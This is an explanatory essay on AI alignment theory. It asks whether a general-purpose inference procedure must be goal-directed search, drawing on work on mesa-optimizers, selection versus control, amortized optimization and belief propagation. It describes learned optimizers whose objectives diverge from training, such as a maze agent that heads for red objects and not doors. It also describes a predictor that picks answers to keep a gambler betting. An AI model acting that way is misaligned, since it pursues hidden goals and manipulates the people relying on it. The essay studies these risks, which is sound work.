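# Why a general-purpose inference procedure need not be goal-directed search

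## What inference, search and optimization mean

Inference means working out from data what is probably true, and optimization means finding whatever does best by some standard. Many programs do both, and the difference hardly matters to someone using a spam filter or a route planner. It matters in AI safety because the behaviour of a neural network comes from numerical weights adjusted by a training process rather than from rules a person wrote, and it is hard to tell from the weights what kind of procedure the network has learned. If it has learned to infer, its output is a claim about the world, but if it has learned to pursue an objective, its output is more like an action taken to achieve that objective, which may differ from the one its makers intended.

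A network that must answer very many different questions cannot store a separate answer to each, so training pushes it towards a general procedure. According to one well-known argument, the shortest such procedure will be a search for whatever scores best on an objective, so generality involves optimization. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what "search" and "optimization" mean, and writers have used these words in different senses.

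### Posteriors, and networks that approximate them

Suppose a drawer holds nine fair coins and one loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Someone takes out a coin without looking, tosses it three times and gets three heads. Is it the loaded one?

Before the tosses, the probability of a fair coin is 0.9 and that of the loaded coin 0.1. These are the prior probabilities. The likelihood is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for a fair coin and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for the loaded one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1125 and 0.0729. Dividing each product by their sum, so that the results add up to one, gives about 0.61 for "fair" and 0.39 for "loaded". That pair of numbers is the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses once the data have come in. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$, the rule is

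$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(h)\,P(d \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(d \mid h')}$$

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration.

The calculation scores both hypotheses and keeps both. The probability of heads on a fourth toss is a weighted average over the two kinds of coin, 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.39 × 0.9, or about 0.66. Reporting only "fair" because it scored higher would be a very small search, since it involves comparing the candidates and keeping the best. Computing the full posterior doesn't require picking a best candidate. An inference procedure is an algorithm that takes data and a question and returns a posterior or an approximation to one.

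The sum is trivial with two hypotheses, but realistic models often have many continuous unknowns, which makes exact calculation impractical. The established remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples from the posterior. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) points out that these methods start from scratch on every new dataset. Amortized inference does most of the computation once, in advance. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes training a neural network on a large collection of simulated or historical inference problems. The trained network can then produce an approximate posterior for a new dataset in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers).

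To train a network on the drawer example, a program might pick a coin at random, simulate three tosses and feed them to the network, which outputs a probability that the coin is loaded. The program then applies a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. This penalty doesn't depend on how anyone later uses the output. Over millions of rounds, the coin is loaded in about 39% of those that produce three heads, so the average penalty for that input is lowest when the network outputs 0.39. A scoring rule like this one, where only the true probabilities earn the best expected score, is called "strictly proper". *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) gives the general result that, with a strictly proper rule and a sufficiently expressive network, training on simulated pairs of unknowns and data approaches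 the true posterior as the number of pairs grows.

Shreshtth and colleagues warn that the learned shortcut becomes less accurate and less stable when new data come from a mechanism unlike the one behind the training problems, so a network trained on this drawer may be wrong about another. Most amortized networks also work for only one statistical model or a narrow family of them. Ko and Domke (2026) tried to widen the range in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*. Their single network takes the observations and a description of the model, given as a list of its prior and likelihood components, and returns a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation to the posterior. The same weights work for models with different numbers of unknowns and observations. On synthetic and real benchmarks, the approximations were competitive with those of methods that solve each problem separately,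 and each problem took much less computation. The network handles many kinds of inference problem, but not all, because one bell curve cannot describe a posterior with two separate peaks. Whether such a network is an optimizer is a separate question, because the usual definition concerns what happens inside it.

### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search.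 Its designer did, among possible tools for holding water. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but the classifier usually doesn't optimize anything itself.

Training, by contrast, does involve an optimizer by this definition, because gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly changes a network's weights in the direction that lowers its error. Hubinger and colleagues call gradient descent the base optimizer. If it happens to produce a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, after the Greek for "below", and the standard by which it searches its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer found that produced good performance in training, not something a programmer wrote down, and outside training it may differ from the objective of the training process. They illustrate this with evolution, though they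 stress that it is only an analogy. Selection for reproductive success produced human brains capable of planning, and people sometimes plan not to have children.

Taken literally, the definition includes some systems that nobody would worry about. For example, a program that fits a line to a set of points by trying many slopes and keeping the one with the smallest error is searching possible outputs for one that scores high on an explicit objective. The definition also excludes anything that reaches a goal without trying alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they ultimately worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think the assumption is reasonable, but add that it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

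### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), written partly in reply to that definition, argues that the word "optimizer" lumps together two rather different things, selection and control. His model of selection is simulated annealing. The algorithm constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a network, receives a score for it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs one. A bad candidate wastes only computing time and does not affect later candidates.

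His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and steering, but it flies only one path. It cannot try ten routes and keep the best, and each turn changes which turns it can make later. The "small target" it hits is small only compared with the other paths it could have taken. The missile need not contain an explicit statement of its objective.

The 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control, which Demski thinks is not obviously right. A thermostat controls temperature through feedback. A plant works like a very complicated thermostat and achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings without an explicit target. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula, though Demski is unsure how real ones work. Such a missile would have a model of the world and an objective but would not search. A chess program combines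 control and selection, because it has to do well in one actual game, where every move counts, and it picks its moves by comparing many possibilities. Demski thinks systems in this series begin to look like agents somewhere before the chess program.

If control without search can be powerful, a network could persistently steer towards a bad outcome without being a mesa-optimizer. Demski thinks such a network could be severely misaligned, though probably not through an explicitly planned betrayal, but he cautions that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to say this with confidence. So showing that a network does not search is not enough to show that it is harmless.

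He also compares the distinction to that between a map and the territory. A search inside a controller can only find what looks good in the controller's model, but the controller's success depends on the world itself. Computing the posterior for the drawer involves only the map, because it scores hypotheses about the coin using tosses that have already happened.

Demski does not claim to have found a sharp boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because gradient descent is clearly selection and often gets noisy feedback. The distinction between offline algorithms, where only the final result matters, and online ones, where every step matters, comes closer, but natural selection is a form of selection that looks more like an online process. By the end, Demski considers that the two words may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system,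 and says he is still somewhat confused. This imprecision is harmless as long as nobody assumes that calling a system a "selection process" settles what it will do.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* also uses the vocabulary of amortized inference. A direct optimizer works out a response to each new situation when it arises. In chess, for example, a tree search program generates possible continuations from the current position, evaluates them and picks a move. An amortized optimizer first learns a function from problems and their solutions, or from some substitute for solutions, and then handles each new problem by evaluating that function once.

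The two also improve differently. Tree search needs only the rules of chess and a great deal of computing, whereas an amortized player would have to see millions of games. Millidge argues that, given unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer finds the best solution to the problem, while the amortized one finds the best posterior over solutions *given its data*. That posterior will not supply brilliant solutions if the data contain none. He counts most of machine learning as amortized, including those forms of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a network learns a policy without planning. Such a policy generalizes the behavior that earned reward in training rather than working out, when it acts, what would earn reward now. Many successful systems combine the two approaches. For example, AlphaGo, the Go program, used learned evaluations to guide a tree search.

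One reader objected that a "direct optimizer" sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer, which is largely fair. Both terms describe a system that searches against an objective when a case arises, and "mesa" adds only that training produced the system. Millidge himself recasts the question about mesa-optimizers as whether training an amortized function tends to produce a direct optimizer inside it. He thought this was hard for networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops, because search usually takes iteration. But he made an exception for models that write out intermediate text and read it back in, as language models that reason step by step do. A commenter doubted even the restricted claim, arguing that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer requires.

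The new terms contribute a name, amortized optimization, for answering competently without searching at the time. They do not, however, separate inference from the pursuit of goals. Millidge's own mathematical example of direct optimization is an inference procedure that adjusts the parameters of an approximate posterior for one data point until the fit is as good as possible. It searches anew for each data point, but the candidates it compares are descriptions of the world. A driving policy learned from reward is amortized, yet it outputs steering commands.

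### Mesa-induction

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input and continue it, with no change to their weights. In a later online exchange, another participant said that pre-training (the initial training on predicting text) had found a mesa-optimizer that does induction in context. Demski hesitated to use the term "mesa-optimizer" and suggested that a model that has learned to do its own induction might sensibly have a different name, such as "mesa-induction".

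He conceded that good reasoning involves some agency in principle, especially under time limits. His 2019 essay contains a reason for this. A clever search has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, and because each evaluation uses computing time, spending that time well is itself a control problem. The other participant accepted "mesa-induction" but maintained that induction is a restricted type of optimization, and explained that "mesa-optimizer" had not been meant to imply agency. The disagreement turned out to be mostly about words, but the choice of word has a practical effect. Readers who meet "mesa-optimizer" tend to assume the mismatched objectives and the planning that the 2019 paper attached to it, which they would have to argue for if the term were "mesa-induction".

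### Four questions for any procedure

None of these distinctions is enough on its own to tell whether a system picks its answers for what they will bring about. Asking four things together comes closer:

1. Does the procedure rank candidates by a score?
2. Are the candidates hypotheses or actions?
3. Does the score depend on what happens after the system gives its answer?
4. Did training or use reward such effects?

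The 2019 definition requires ranking, though Demski's controllers are a reason not to rely on that definition alone. Two kinds of search differ in what they rank. In a search over hypotheses, the candidates are descriptions of the world, scored by prior plausibility and fit to the data, as when a program tries different slopes for a line. In a search over actions, the candidates are moves, plans or outputs, scored by their predicted results, as in chess.

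A predictor can answer questions about consequences without having its answers scored on the consequences they produce. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a proposal for safer AI on this difference. A predictor may forecast what agents will do, and even what its own published answers will cause, without choosing those answers for their effects. Suppose the drawer network reports its 39% to a gambler who is deciding whether to keep betting. If the network computes the figure from the tosses alone, the gambler's reaction does not affect it. If the network instead considers several figures, predicts which one will keep the gambler betting and reports that one, it has what may be called reach beyond the query, meaning that it chooses an answer partly for its effects on something other than the accuracy of that answer.

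The question about reward concerns the system's history and surroundings. Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant when its objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, so the effects of the deployed network's answers cannot influence which network training produces. The simulated drawer meets this condition. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of refining language models, does not, because it rewards outputs for their effect on raters' preferences. The condition also applies to choosing between finished versions of a network. A casino that deploys ten versions of the drawer network and keeps the one whose customers bet the most has rewarded effects on the world, even if it trained all ten only on simulated coins.

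## A maze solver and the argument from compression

The best-known case for expecting a general procedure to be an optimizer is in the 2019 paper that also supplied the definition. Hubinger and colleagues gave two arguments, one about how short a program can be and one about how much work training can do in advance. They deliberately kept to theory and gave no examples, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and because without a precise definition of "optimizer" it would have been hard to tell whether a given network was one.

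### Why a short program might be a search

A policy is a rule for what to output in each situation, and its description length is the number of bits needed to write it down. The compression argument runs as follows:

1. In some tasks, only a very complex policy performs well.
2. Training methods generally favour learned algorithms of low complexity.
3. Other things being equal, then, training favours a highly compressed version of that complex policy.
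4. One way to compress a policy is to exploit general features of the task instead of memorizing the right output for every input.
5. A mesa-optimizer does this, because training only has to encode how to search for the policy, not the policy itself.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where the details vary widely but the overall structure stays the same. Chess has an enormous number of positions, but the same tree search, guided by rules of thumb, works well in all of them. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, and a classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress.

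In their simplest example, the learned algorithm receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn takes many bits, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. Training that selects for short descriptions might therefore find a program that solves all mazes, even if the training data contained only one.

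The paper gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions with two ways on at each, so that the list of turns takes 10,000 bits. A program could instead find the route by breadth-first search, a standard method. It marks every junction one step from the entrance, then every unmarked junction one step from those, and so on, recording which junction it reached each one from. When it reaches the finish, it traces these records back to the entrance. A program of about 300 characters can do this. At eight bits a character, that is 2,400 bits, roughly a quarter of the length of the list. With only 1,000 junctions, the list would be shorter than the program, and the same argument would favour memorizing.

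Another maze in the paper shows why a learned search would matter for safety. An agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

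### The goal comes with the task

Step 4 of the argument describes a large class of procedures, those that exploit regularities in the task. Step 5 picks out one member of this class, the mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues carefully call "an example of such a policy". The first four steps give no reason to favour that example over the other members.

The maze task itself favours goal-directed search. The required output is a route to the finish, and training scores the route by whether it gets there. The goal is therefore part of the problem, and any general solver has to turn a start and a finish into a sequence of moves.

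Suppose the network must instead report how many dead ends a maze contains. A short program can go through the squares one at a time and count those with exactly one opening. It works on every maze, and compression favours it over a stored list of answers for the same reason that it favours the path-finder over a list of turns. But the program doesn't compare candidates or work towards a goal.

Suppose eight squares of the map are missing, each equally likely to be open or blocked, and the network must give the probability that a route exists. A program could run a path-finder on each of the 256 possible maps and report the fraction in which it found a route. If it finds a route in 64 of them, the answer is 0.25. This program searches over moves 256 times, but it doesn't output a route and has no preference for maps that contain one. If the network implemented this program, someone who found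 the path-finder in its weights could easily mistake it for evidence of a goal.

Even the original maze solver only partly matches the worrying case. It searches over possible moves, so it is an optimizer by the 2019 definition. But its score depends only on the map, not on what people later do with the printed route, and training on mazes doesn't reward it for influencing what they do.

### Work done in training and work done at run time

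The second argument concerns the variety of cases a system must handle. Hubinger and colleagues measure "optimization power" in bits, where one bit halves a space of possible policies. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by selecting a finely tuned algorithm, or the algorithm can supply them by selecting finely tuned actions when it runs.

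Many models of the time used far more computation in training than in operation. For these models, they thought it generally better for training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of heuristics. Chess and Go were exceptions, and the best programs for them contained a hand-written tree search. Their explanation is that training has to find heuristics that hold in every case, but a search only has to solve the current one.

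They turn this into a toy model. An environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend, a number roughly proportional to the length of training. It costs $f(x)$ of them to build an algorithm that can apply $x$ bits of its own at run time. Training spreads the remaining $P - f(x)$ bits over all $N$ instances, while the run-time bits apply in full to whichever instance comes up. If training chooses $x$ so as to maximize the total for each instance, then

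$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

subject to $P - f(x) \ge 0$.

Take $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x$, so that each bit of run-time optimization uses up ten bits of training and $x$ can be at most 100. With $N = 5$, an algorithm that does no optimization of its own gets 1000/5 = 200 bits per instance, while putting everything into run-time ability gives only 100, so $x = 0$ is best. With $N = 100$, the first option gives 10 bits per instance and the second still gives 100, so $x = 100$ is best. The two options are equal at $N = 10$. In general, one more bit at run time adds 1 to the total per instance and takes away $f'(x)/N$, so it increases the total as long as $f'(x) < N$.

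The switch is this abrupt only because $f(x)$ is linear. If $f(x) = x^2/10$, so that each further bit takes more to obtain than the last, the best choice for five instances is $x = 25$, which gives 212.5 bits per instance, compared with 200 with no run-time work. The model then predicts a mixture of stored heuristics and run-time work, with the share of run-time work growing as the number of instances increases.

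Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One is that it is clear what counts as an instance, which they admit is vague. A more important one is that $f$ does not depend on $N$. Their reason is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they grant that the independence won't be complete. This assumption may be too generous. Efficient search usually relies on knowledge of its domain, and a more varied environment may call for more knowledge. Suppose each run-time bit requires $2N$ bits of training instead of 10. The total becomes $1000/N - x$, so run-time optimization always lowers it, however many instances there are. The argument therefore works only if the training needed to build a good searcher grows more slowly than the variety it has to handle.

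### What the bits measure

Another difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that $x$ counts halvings of a space of possibilities, and both evidence and ranking can halve such a space.

If a coin is hidden in one of 1,024 boxes, ten yes-or-no clues that each rule out half of the remaining boxes are enough to find it, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A program that uses the clues to name the right box narrows 1,024 possibilities to one, which is ten bits of narrowing. A route planner that picks the shortest of 1,024 routes also does ten bits. The first program updates on evidence and the second ranks actions, but $x = 10$ in the formula for both. So when $N$ grows and the model favours a larger $x$, it favours more narrowing at run time. The formula has no term for what the possibilities are, which determines whether the narrowing is inference or a search for good actions.

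NicholasKees and janus (2022) run into the same ambiguity in *Searching for Search*. They consider an image classifier, which takes in a huge range of noisy images and, layer by layer, narrows each one down to a probability distribution concentrated on a single class. They note that, despite all this narrowing, it doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, gives binary search as one of three standard examples of search. It starts with every option and discards half of them in each round, just as the coin-finder does. Demski adds in *Selection vs Control* that the measure is fairly objective only when the space of possibilities is given explicitly, which it isn't for a controller.

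### Running time, reachability and small circuits

Hubinger and colleagues list several reasons why training might not produce a search even where one would be useful. The most obvious is running time. A mesa-optimizer does some of the optimization work each time the network runs, which takes time. Training that penalizes slow algorithms therefore favours heuristics worked out in advance. For this reason they expect a penalty on running time to disfavour mesa-optimizers, although they expect a penalty on description length to favour them.

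This leads them to conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit computes an answer by passing ones and zeros through simple logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. They call the conjecture speculative and do not prove it. If it is true, whether the minimal solution is a search depends on whether we minimize the program's length or the work it does.

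A time penalty also has a safety drawback. If a mesa-optimizer arises despite the penalty, the penalty may push its objective further from the intended one, because pursuing a simple proxy takes less computation than working out what serves the intended goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. The child would have to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than simply disliking pain.

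Training also may not be able to reach a search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it needs a path through the possible networks along which performance rises more or less steadily. But a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it helps. A generator of candidates, for example, is of little use without something to evaluate them. Hubinger and colleagues use the term reachability for whether training can get to an algorithm, and they think it depends a good deal on how well training can cross stretches where performance doesn't improve.

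The design of the network also affects whether it learns to search. A lookup table that learns each answer separately can never be a mesa-optimizer. A network that can store intermediate results and return to them can compute for longer, which makes search more feasible. If programmers build a tree search into the system by hand, the network gains less from learning one. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that evolution works on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and that this adds pressure towards compact designs. Gradient descent lacks this pressure because it sets the weights directly. They think a hypothetical training method that looked for the shortest source code would more plausibly produce an optimizer, but that this is less clear for realistic methods.

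### Can a network without loops afford a search?

Critics have applied the point about running time to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Searching for Search* compares a chess program that explores future moves with one that looks up a memorized answer. The searching program may have fewer lines of code, but it takes more computation to run. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take per prediction. Its layers also have separate weights, so if a search needs the same evaluation in several layers, training must produce a copy for each, which increases the description length.

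For the 10,000-junction maze, the search program was short because it specified one round of marking junctions and repeated it. Without loops, each round needs its own instructions. Even at 100 bits a round, 10,000 rounds take a million bits, a hundred times as many as the list of turns, so memorizing the maze now takes fewer bits than searching it. If the network had to solve a thousand such mazes, the lists would total 10 million bits and the search would be shorter again. But the search would still need 10,000 rounds in sequence, far more than a transformer has layers.

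An unfinished 2025 essay, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, makes a similar objection by comparing weights with genes. The same gene can act countless times in a lifetime, so a single mutation can set up a repeating process. An ordinary transformer uses each weight once in a forward pass, so to repeat an evaluation, many sets of weights would have to develop the same arrangement independently. The author posted the draft early after finding a paper that seemed to refute it, in which simplified one-layer transformers had learned a variant of gradient descent. The author later decided that the problems studied in that paper were too specific to count against the general claim.

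The objection has some force, but the essay overstates it by describing gradient descent as improving one weight at a time. Each update changes all the weights together, although it calculates each change as if the other weights were fixed. The limit on steps also applies only to a single pass, which is why Millidge makes an exception for language models that write out their reasoning. These models reuse the same weights for every word.

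### The exchange between Wentworth and Vendrov

In August 2022 Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. Two days later johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that critics were wrongly picturing a program that generates complete plans, throws out the bad ones and repeats. That method is wasteful. People planning a trip to the grocery store instead look first for a free slot in their calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then choose a shop near wherever they will be.

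Programs can use the same trick, which computer scientists call problem relaxation. A maze solver can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance from any point to the finish as a rough estimate of how far there is to go. The path-finding algorithm A* uses estimates like this to decide where to explore next. One general method can produce such estimates for many different problems, so a search can be both efficient and general. Wentworth adds that rules of thumb tend to depend on the environment and not much on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful on a road trip whatever the destination. This is relevant to the toy model's doubtful assumption, because when knowledge serves many goals, less is needed to handle each new one. Such knowledge helps less when the environments also differ.

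Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a goal or problem from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. It can also call itself. For example, to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same method to find a route to Sacramento. He argues that compactness favours a single search module that accepts any goal over many specialized modules.

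In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov called problem relaxation a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, and said he had moved substantially toward that view. But he thought the argument from self-calling worked only for networks with loops, and he still held that the compression argument in the 2019 paper was wrong for current machine learning, because training doesn't reward short descriptions. As he understood the standard explanation, large networks generalize because gradient descent, combined with a common penalty on large weights, finds solutions with a small sum of squared weights. A network with small weights can still take a very long description.

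Wentworth's essay had linked training to simplicity in a different way. A policy that needs fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so it takes up more of the space of possible networks, and training is more likely to land on it. Vendrov replied that, if this were right, one should be able to shrink the language model GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, models could be shrunk to only about half their size before their performance dropped dramatically. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, saw no conflict between this limit and Wentworth's claim. He argued that if half of all directions in the space of weights made no difference, that would already be a very large target, and those directions need not line up with individual weights that one could delete. He also had unpublished mathematics suggesting that solutions with fewer and smaller independent features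 take up more room. He thought this sounded like a measure of complexity, though perhaps not exactly description length. Vendrov agreed that his view depended on whether the two were equivalent.

Step 2 of the compression argument is therefore plausible if we read "complexity" loosely, but nobody in this exchange showed that training favours short programs in the sense the maze example requires.

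### How wide a definition of search can be

Wentworth's definition makes search easier to expect in a network, partly because the definition is so broad. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Oliver Sourbut objected that it seems to include fitting a line by the standard least-squares formula. To find the line through the origin with the smallest squared error for the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), the formula multiplies each pair of coordinates, adds the products and divides by the sum of the squared first coordinates. This gives a slope of 29/14, or about 2.07. The formula returns the best solution to the problem, but the calculation never considers a second slope. Sourbut would call the formula a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for algorithms that evaluate proposals.

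Some maze solvers are no easier to classify. In a maze without loops, a walker who keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will eventually pass through every corridor, including the one with the finish. The rule is very short, and the walker never compares two routes. But the walker does enter dead ends and come back out of them, much as a search program would.

Hudson tried to write a definition of search that would cover every reasonable case. It had to allow for candidates that are actions, intermediate points or final outcomes, considered singly or in groups, and for almost any way of revising the list. Hudson concluded that such a definition is too broad to help find search in a network. Many of the algorithms it covers also don't suggest that the system has an overall goal. Hudson doubts that looking for search as a whole is worthwhile and suggests looking for smaller components, such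 as steps that evaluate or eliminate options.

The same essay, though, assumes that conclusively showing the absence of search "would imply a lack of generalization ability". This is equivalent to assuming that anything that generalizes must search. The program that counts dead ends is a counterexample, because it handles any new maze without searching.

### The missing premise

If training favours short algorithms and the questions vary enough, the two 2019 arguments give good reason to expect a short, general procedure. To conclude that this procedure searches for good actions, one must also assume that the required answers are plans or actions, that training scores them by their consequences, and that no simple rule does as well. Tic-tac-toe fails the last condition because a simple rule plays it as well as search does. Mazes and chess meet these conditions, but counting dead ends and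 reporting a posterior do not.

Arguments for inner search often assume the premise without stating it. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, observed that agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they could not have memorized, and that if failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality. Wentworth agreed that he had missed an important point. But the agents in this argument act, and their survival depends on the results. A network that estimates the bias of a coin also receives sequences of tosses it has never seen, and to handle them it needs a general way of updating its estimate.

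One of the first comments on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a pure predictor could also become a mesa-optimizer if its data were varied enough. That is possible, but variety alone doesn't cause it. Something else would have to make planning useful for prediction, such as data produced by people who plan. The paper treats that as a separate consideration.

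In a comment on johnswentworth's essay, Daniel Murfet put the question in statistical terms. Leaving neural networks aside, he asked whether there is a general principle by which general-purpose search algorithms come to dominate the posterior in Bayesian inference on sequences of various lengths. Nobody in the thread answered him.

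## Message passing on a graph

The program that counts dead ends is general and doesn't search, but it is a toy example. Belief propagation, also called message passing, is a more serious test of whether a general procedure must be an optimizer. It is a short routine that can answer a wide range of questions about probabilities. Engineers use it to decode messages sent over noisy channels and to restore damaged images, among other uses.

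### One routine for every tree

Many probabilistic models are products of small tables, or factors, that each involve only one or two variables. Suppose a delivery comes to a shop on 60% of days. On half of those days a neighbour sees the van, and on other days there is no van to see. Let $X_1 = 1$ mean that a delivery came and $X_2 = 1$ that the neighbour saw a van. One factor holds the probabilities of $X_1$, and the other holds the probabilities of $X_2$ for each value of $X_1$. Multiplying them gives the probability of every combination:

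| Delivery ($X_1$) | Van seen ($X_2$) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The marginal of a variable gives the probability of each of its values, summed over all values of the other variables. With two variables, the marginals are easy to compute from a table of joint probabilities. But each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows, so a table for twenty such variables needs more than a million.

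Message passing avoids the big table. Picture the model as a graph, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two that share a factor. A message along a line is a list of numbers, one for each value of the variable at the receiving end. To compute the message from variable $i$ to its neighbour $j$, the program does three things:

1. It multiplies together the messages that have reached $i$ from its other neighbours, along with any factor that involves $i$ alone.
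2. It multiplies the result by the factor that links $i$ and $j$.
3. It adds up over all the values of $i$.

If $\phi_i$ is the factor on $i$ alone, $\psi_{ij}$ the factor on the pair and $N(i) \setminus j$ the set of neighbours of $i$ other than $j$, the message is

$$m_{i \to j}(x_j) = \sum_{x_i} \psi_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\, \phi_i(x_i) \prod_{k \in N(i) \setminus j} m_{k \to i}(x_i)$$

Once a variable has messages from all its neighbours, the program computes the variable's marginal by multiplying the messages and the variable's own factor together, then rescaling the products to add up to one.

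In the delivery model, the message from $X_2$ to $X_1$ has two entries. The sum is 1 + 0 = 1 for "no delivery" and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for "delivery". Multiplying by the factor on $X_1$ leaves 0.4 and 0.6, so a delivery correctly has probability 0.6. If the neighbour then reports a van, the program adds a factor on $X_2$ that is 0 for "no van" and 1 for "van", and the message becomes 0 and 0.5. The products are 0 and 0.3, which rescale to 0 and 1, so a delivery certainly came.

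The answer is exact if the graph is a tree, meaning that only one path connects any two variables. Cutting a line in a tree leaves two pieces with no variable in common. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a lemma that lets one add up each piece separately and multiply the two totals, which takes less computation than adding up every product of a term from one piece and a term from the other. A message therefore completely summarizes the piece it comes from. In a graph with a loop, the same evidence can reach a variable by two routes, and the routine counts it twice.

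A chain of twenty yes-or-no variables has nineteen lines. Each line carries one message in each direction, and each message takes about four products, so roughly 150 multiplications give all twenty marginals. Forty variables take a little over 300, whereas the full table would have about a trillion rows. If the number of states per variable is fixed and each factor involves at most two variables, the work grows in proportion to the number of variables. (Loops can make exact inference intractable.)

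The same three steps work beyond the delivery example because the graph, the factors, the observations and the variable in question are all inputs. One short program can therefore answer every marginal query on every tree-shaped model. We would expect this kind of procedure from the compression argument, since it uses general structure instead of storing answers. The program keeps weights for both values of $X_1$ throughout and reports them, without ranking the values as candidates.

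### Replacing the sum with a maximum

Suppose a programmer changes one word in step 3, so that the program takes the largest value instead of adding the values up. The message from $X_2$ to $X_1$ is now 1 for "no delivery" and 0.5 for "delivery". Multiplying by 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.4 and 0.3, so "no delivery" has the larger value. Each result is the probability of the most probable complete story with that value of $X_1$. The most probable story overall, at 0.4, is that no delivery came and the neighbour saw no van.

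Sum-product and max-product give opposite answers about the delivery, and both are right because they answer different questions. Max-product looks for the single most probable story, which is "no delivery, no van". Sum-product gives the probability that a delivery came by adding up the stories that include one. There are two, each with probability 0.3, so the total is 0.6 and a delivery is more likely than not.

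Both versions work because multiplication distributes over both addition and the maximum. For addition, this is the school rule $ab + ac = a(b + c)$. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) give the counterpart for maxima, $\max\{ab, ac\} = a \cdot \max\{b, c\}$, which holds when the numbers are not negative. Aji and McEliece, in *The Generalized Distributive Law and Free Energy Minimization*, treat belief propagation as a case of a general law they had published in 2000. The law covers any pair of operations with the required algebraic properties, so the same program can do inference or optimization on a tree with only one operation changed.

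Another such pair is minimum and addition. If the factors hold travel times between towns on successive stages of a journey, the same routine finds the quickest route by adding times where it used to multiply probabilities and taking the minimum where it used to sum. With different pairs of operations, then, one routine can compute a probability, find the most likely explanation or plan a trip. In the first section's terms, computing the probability is not a search, finding the explanation is a search over hypotheses, and planning the trip is a search over actions.

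The three programs are about equally long, so a preference for short programs does not favour any of them, but the training target can. Suppose a network's answer about the delivery is scored with the logarithmic penalty from the drawer example. The average penalty is about 0.67 if the network reports the sum-product answer, 0.6, and about 0.73 if it reports 0.43, the probability obtained by rescaling the max-product numbers. Training on prediction therefore favours the sum. Training that rewarded short journeys would favour the minimum, and little else in the program would have to change. This is a reason not to assume that inference and planning need very different programs.

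### Is all inference optimization?

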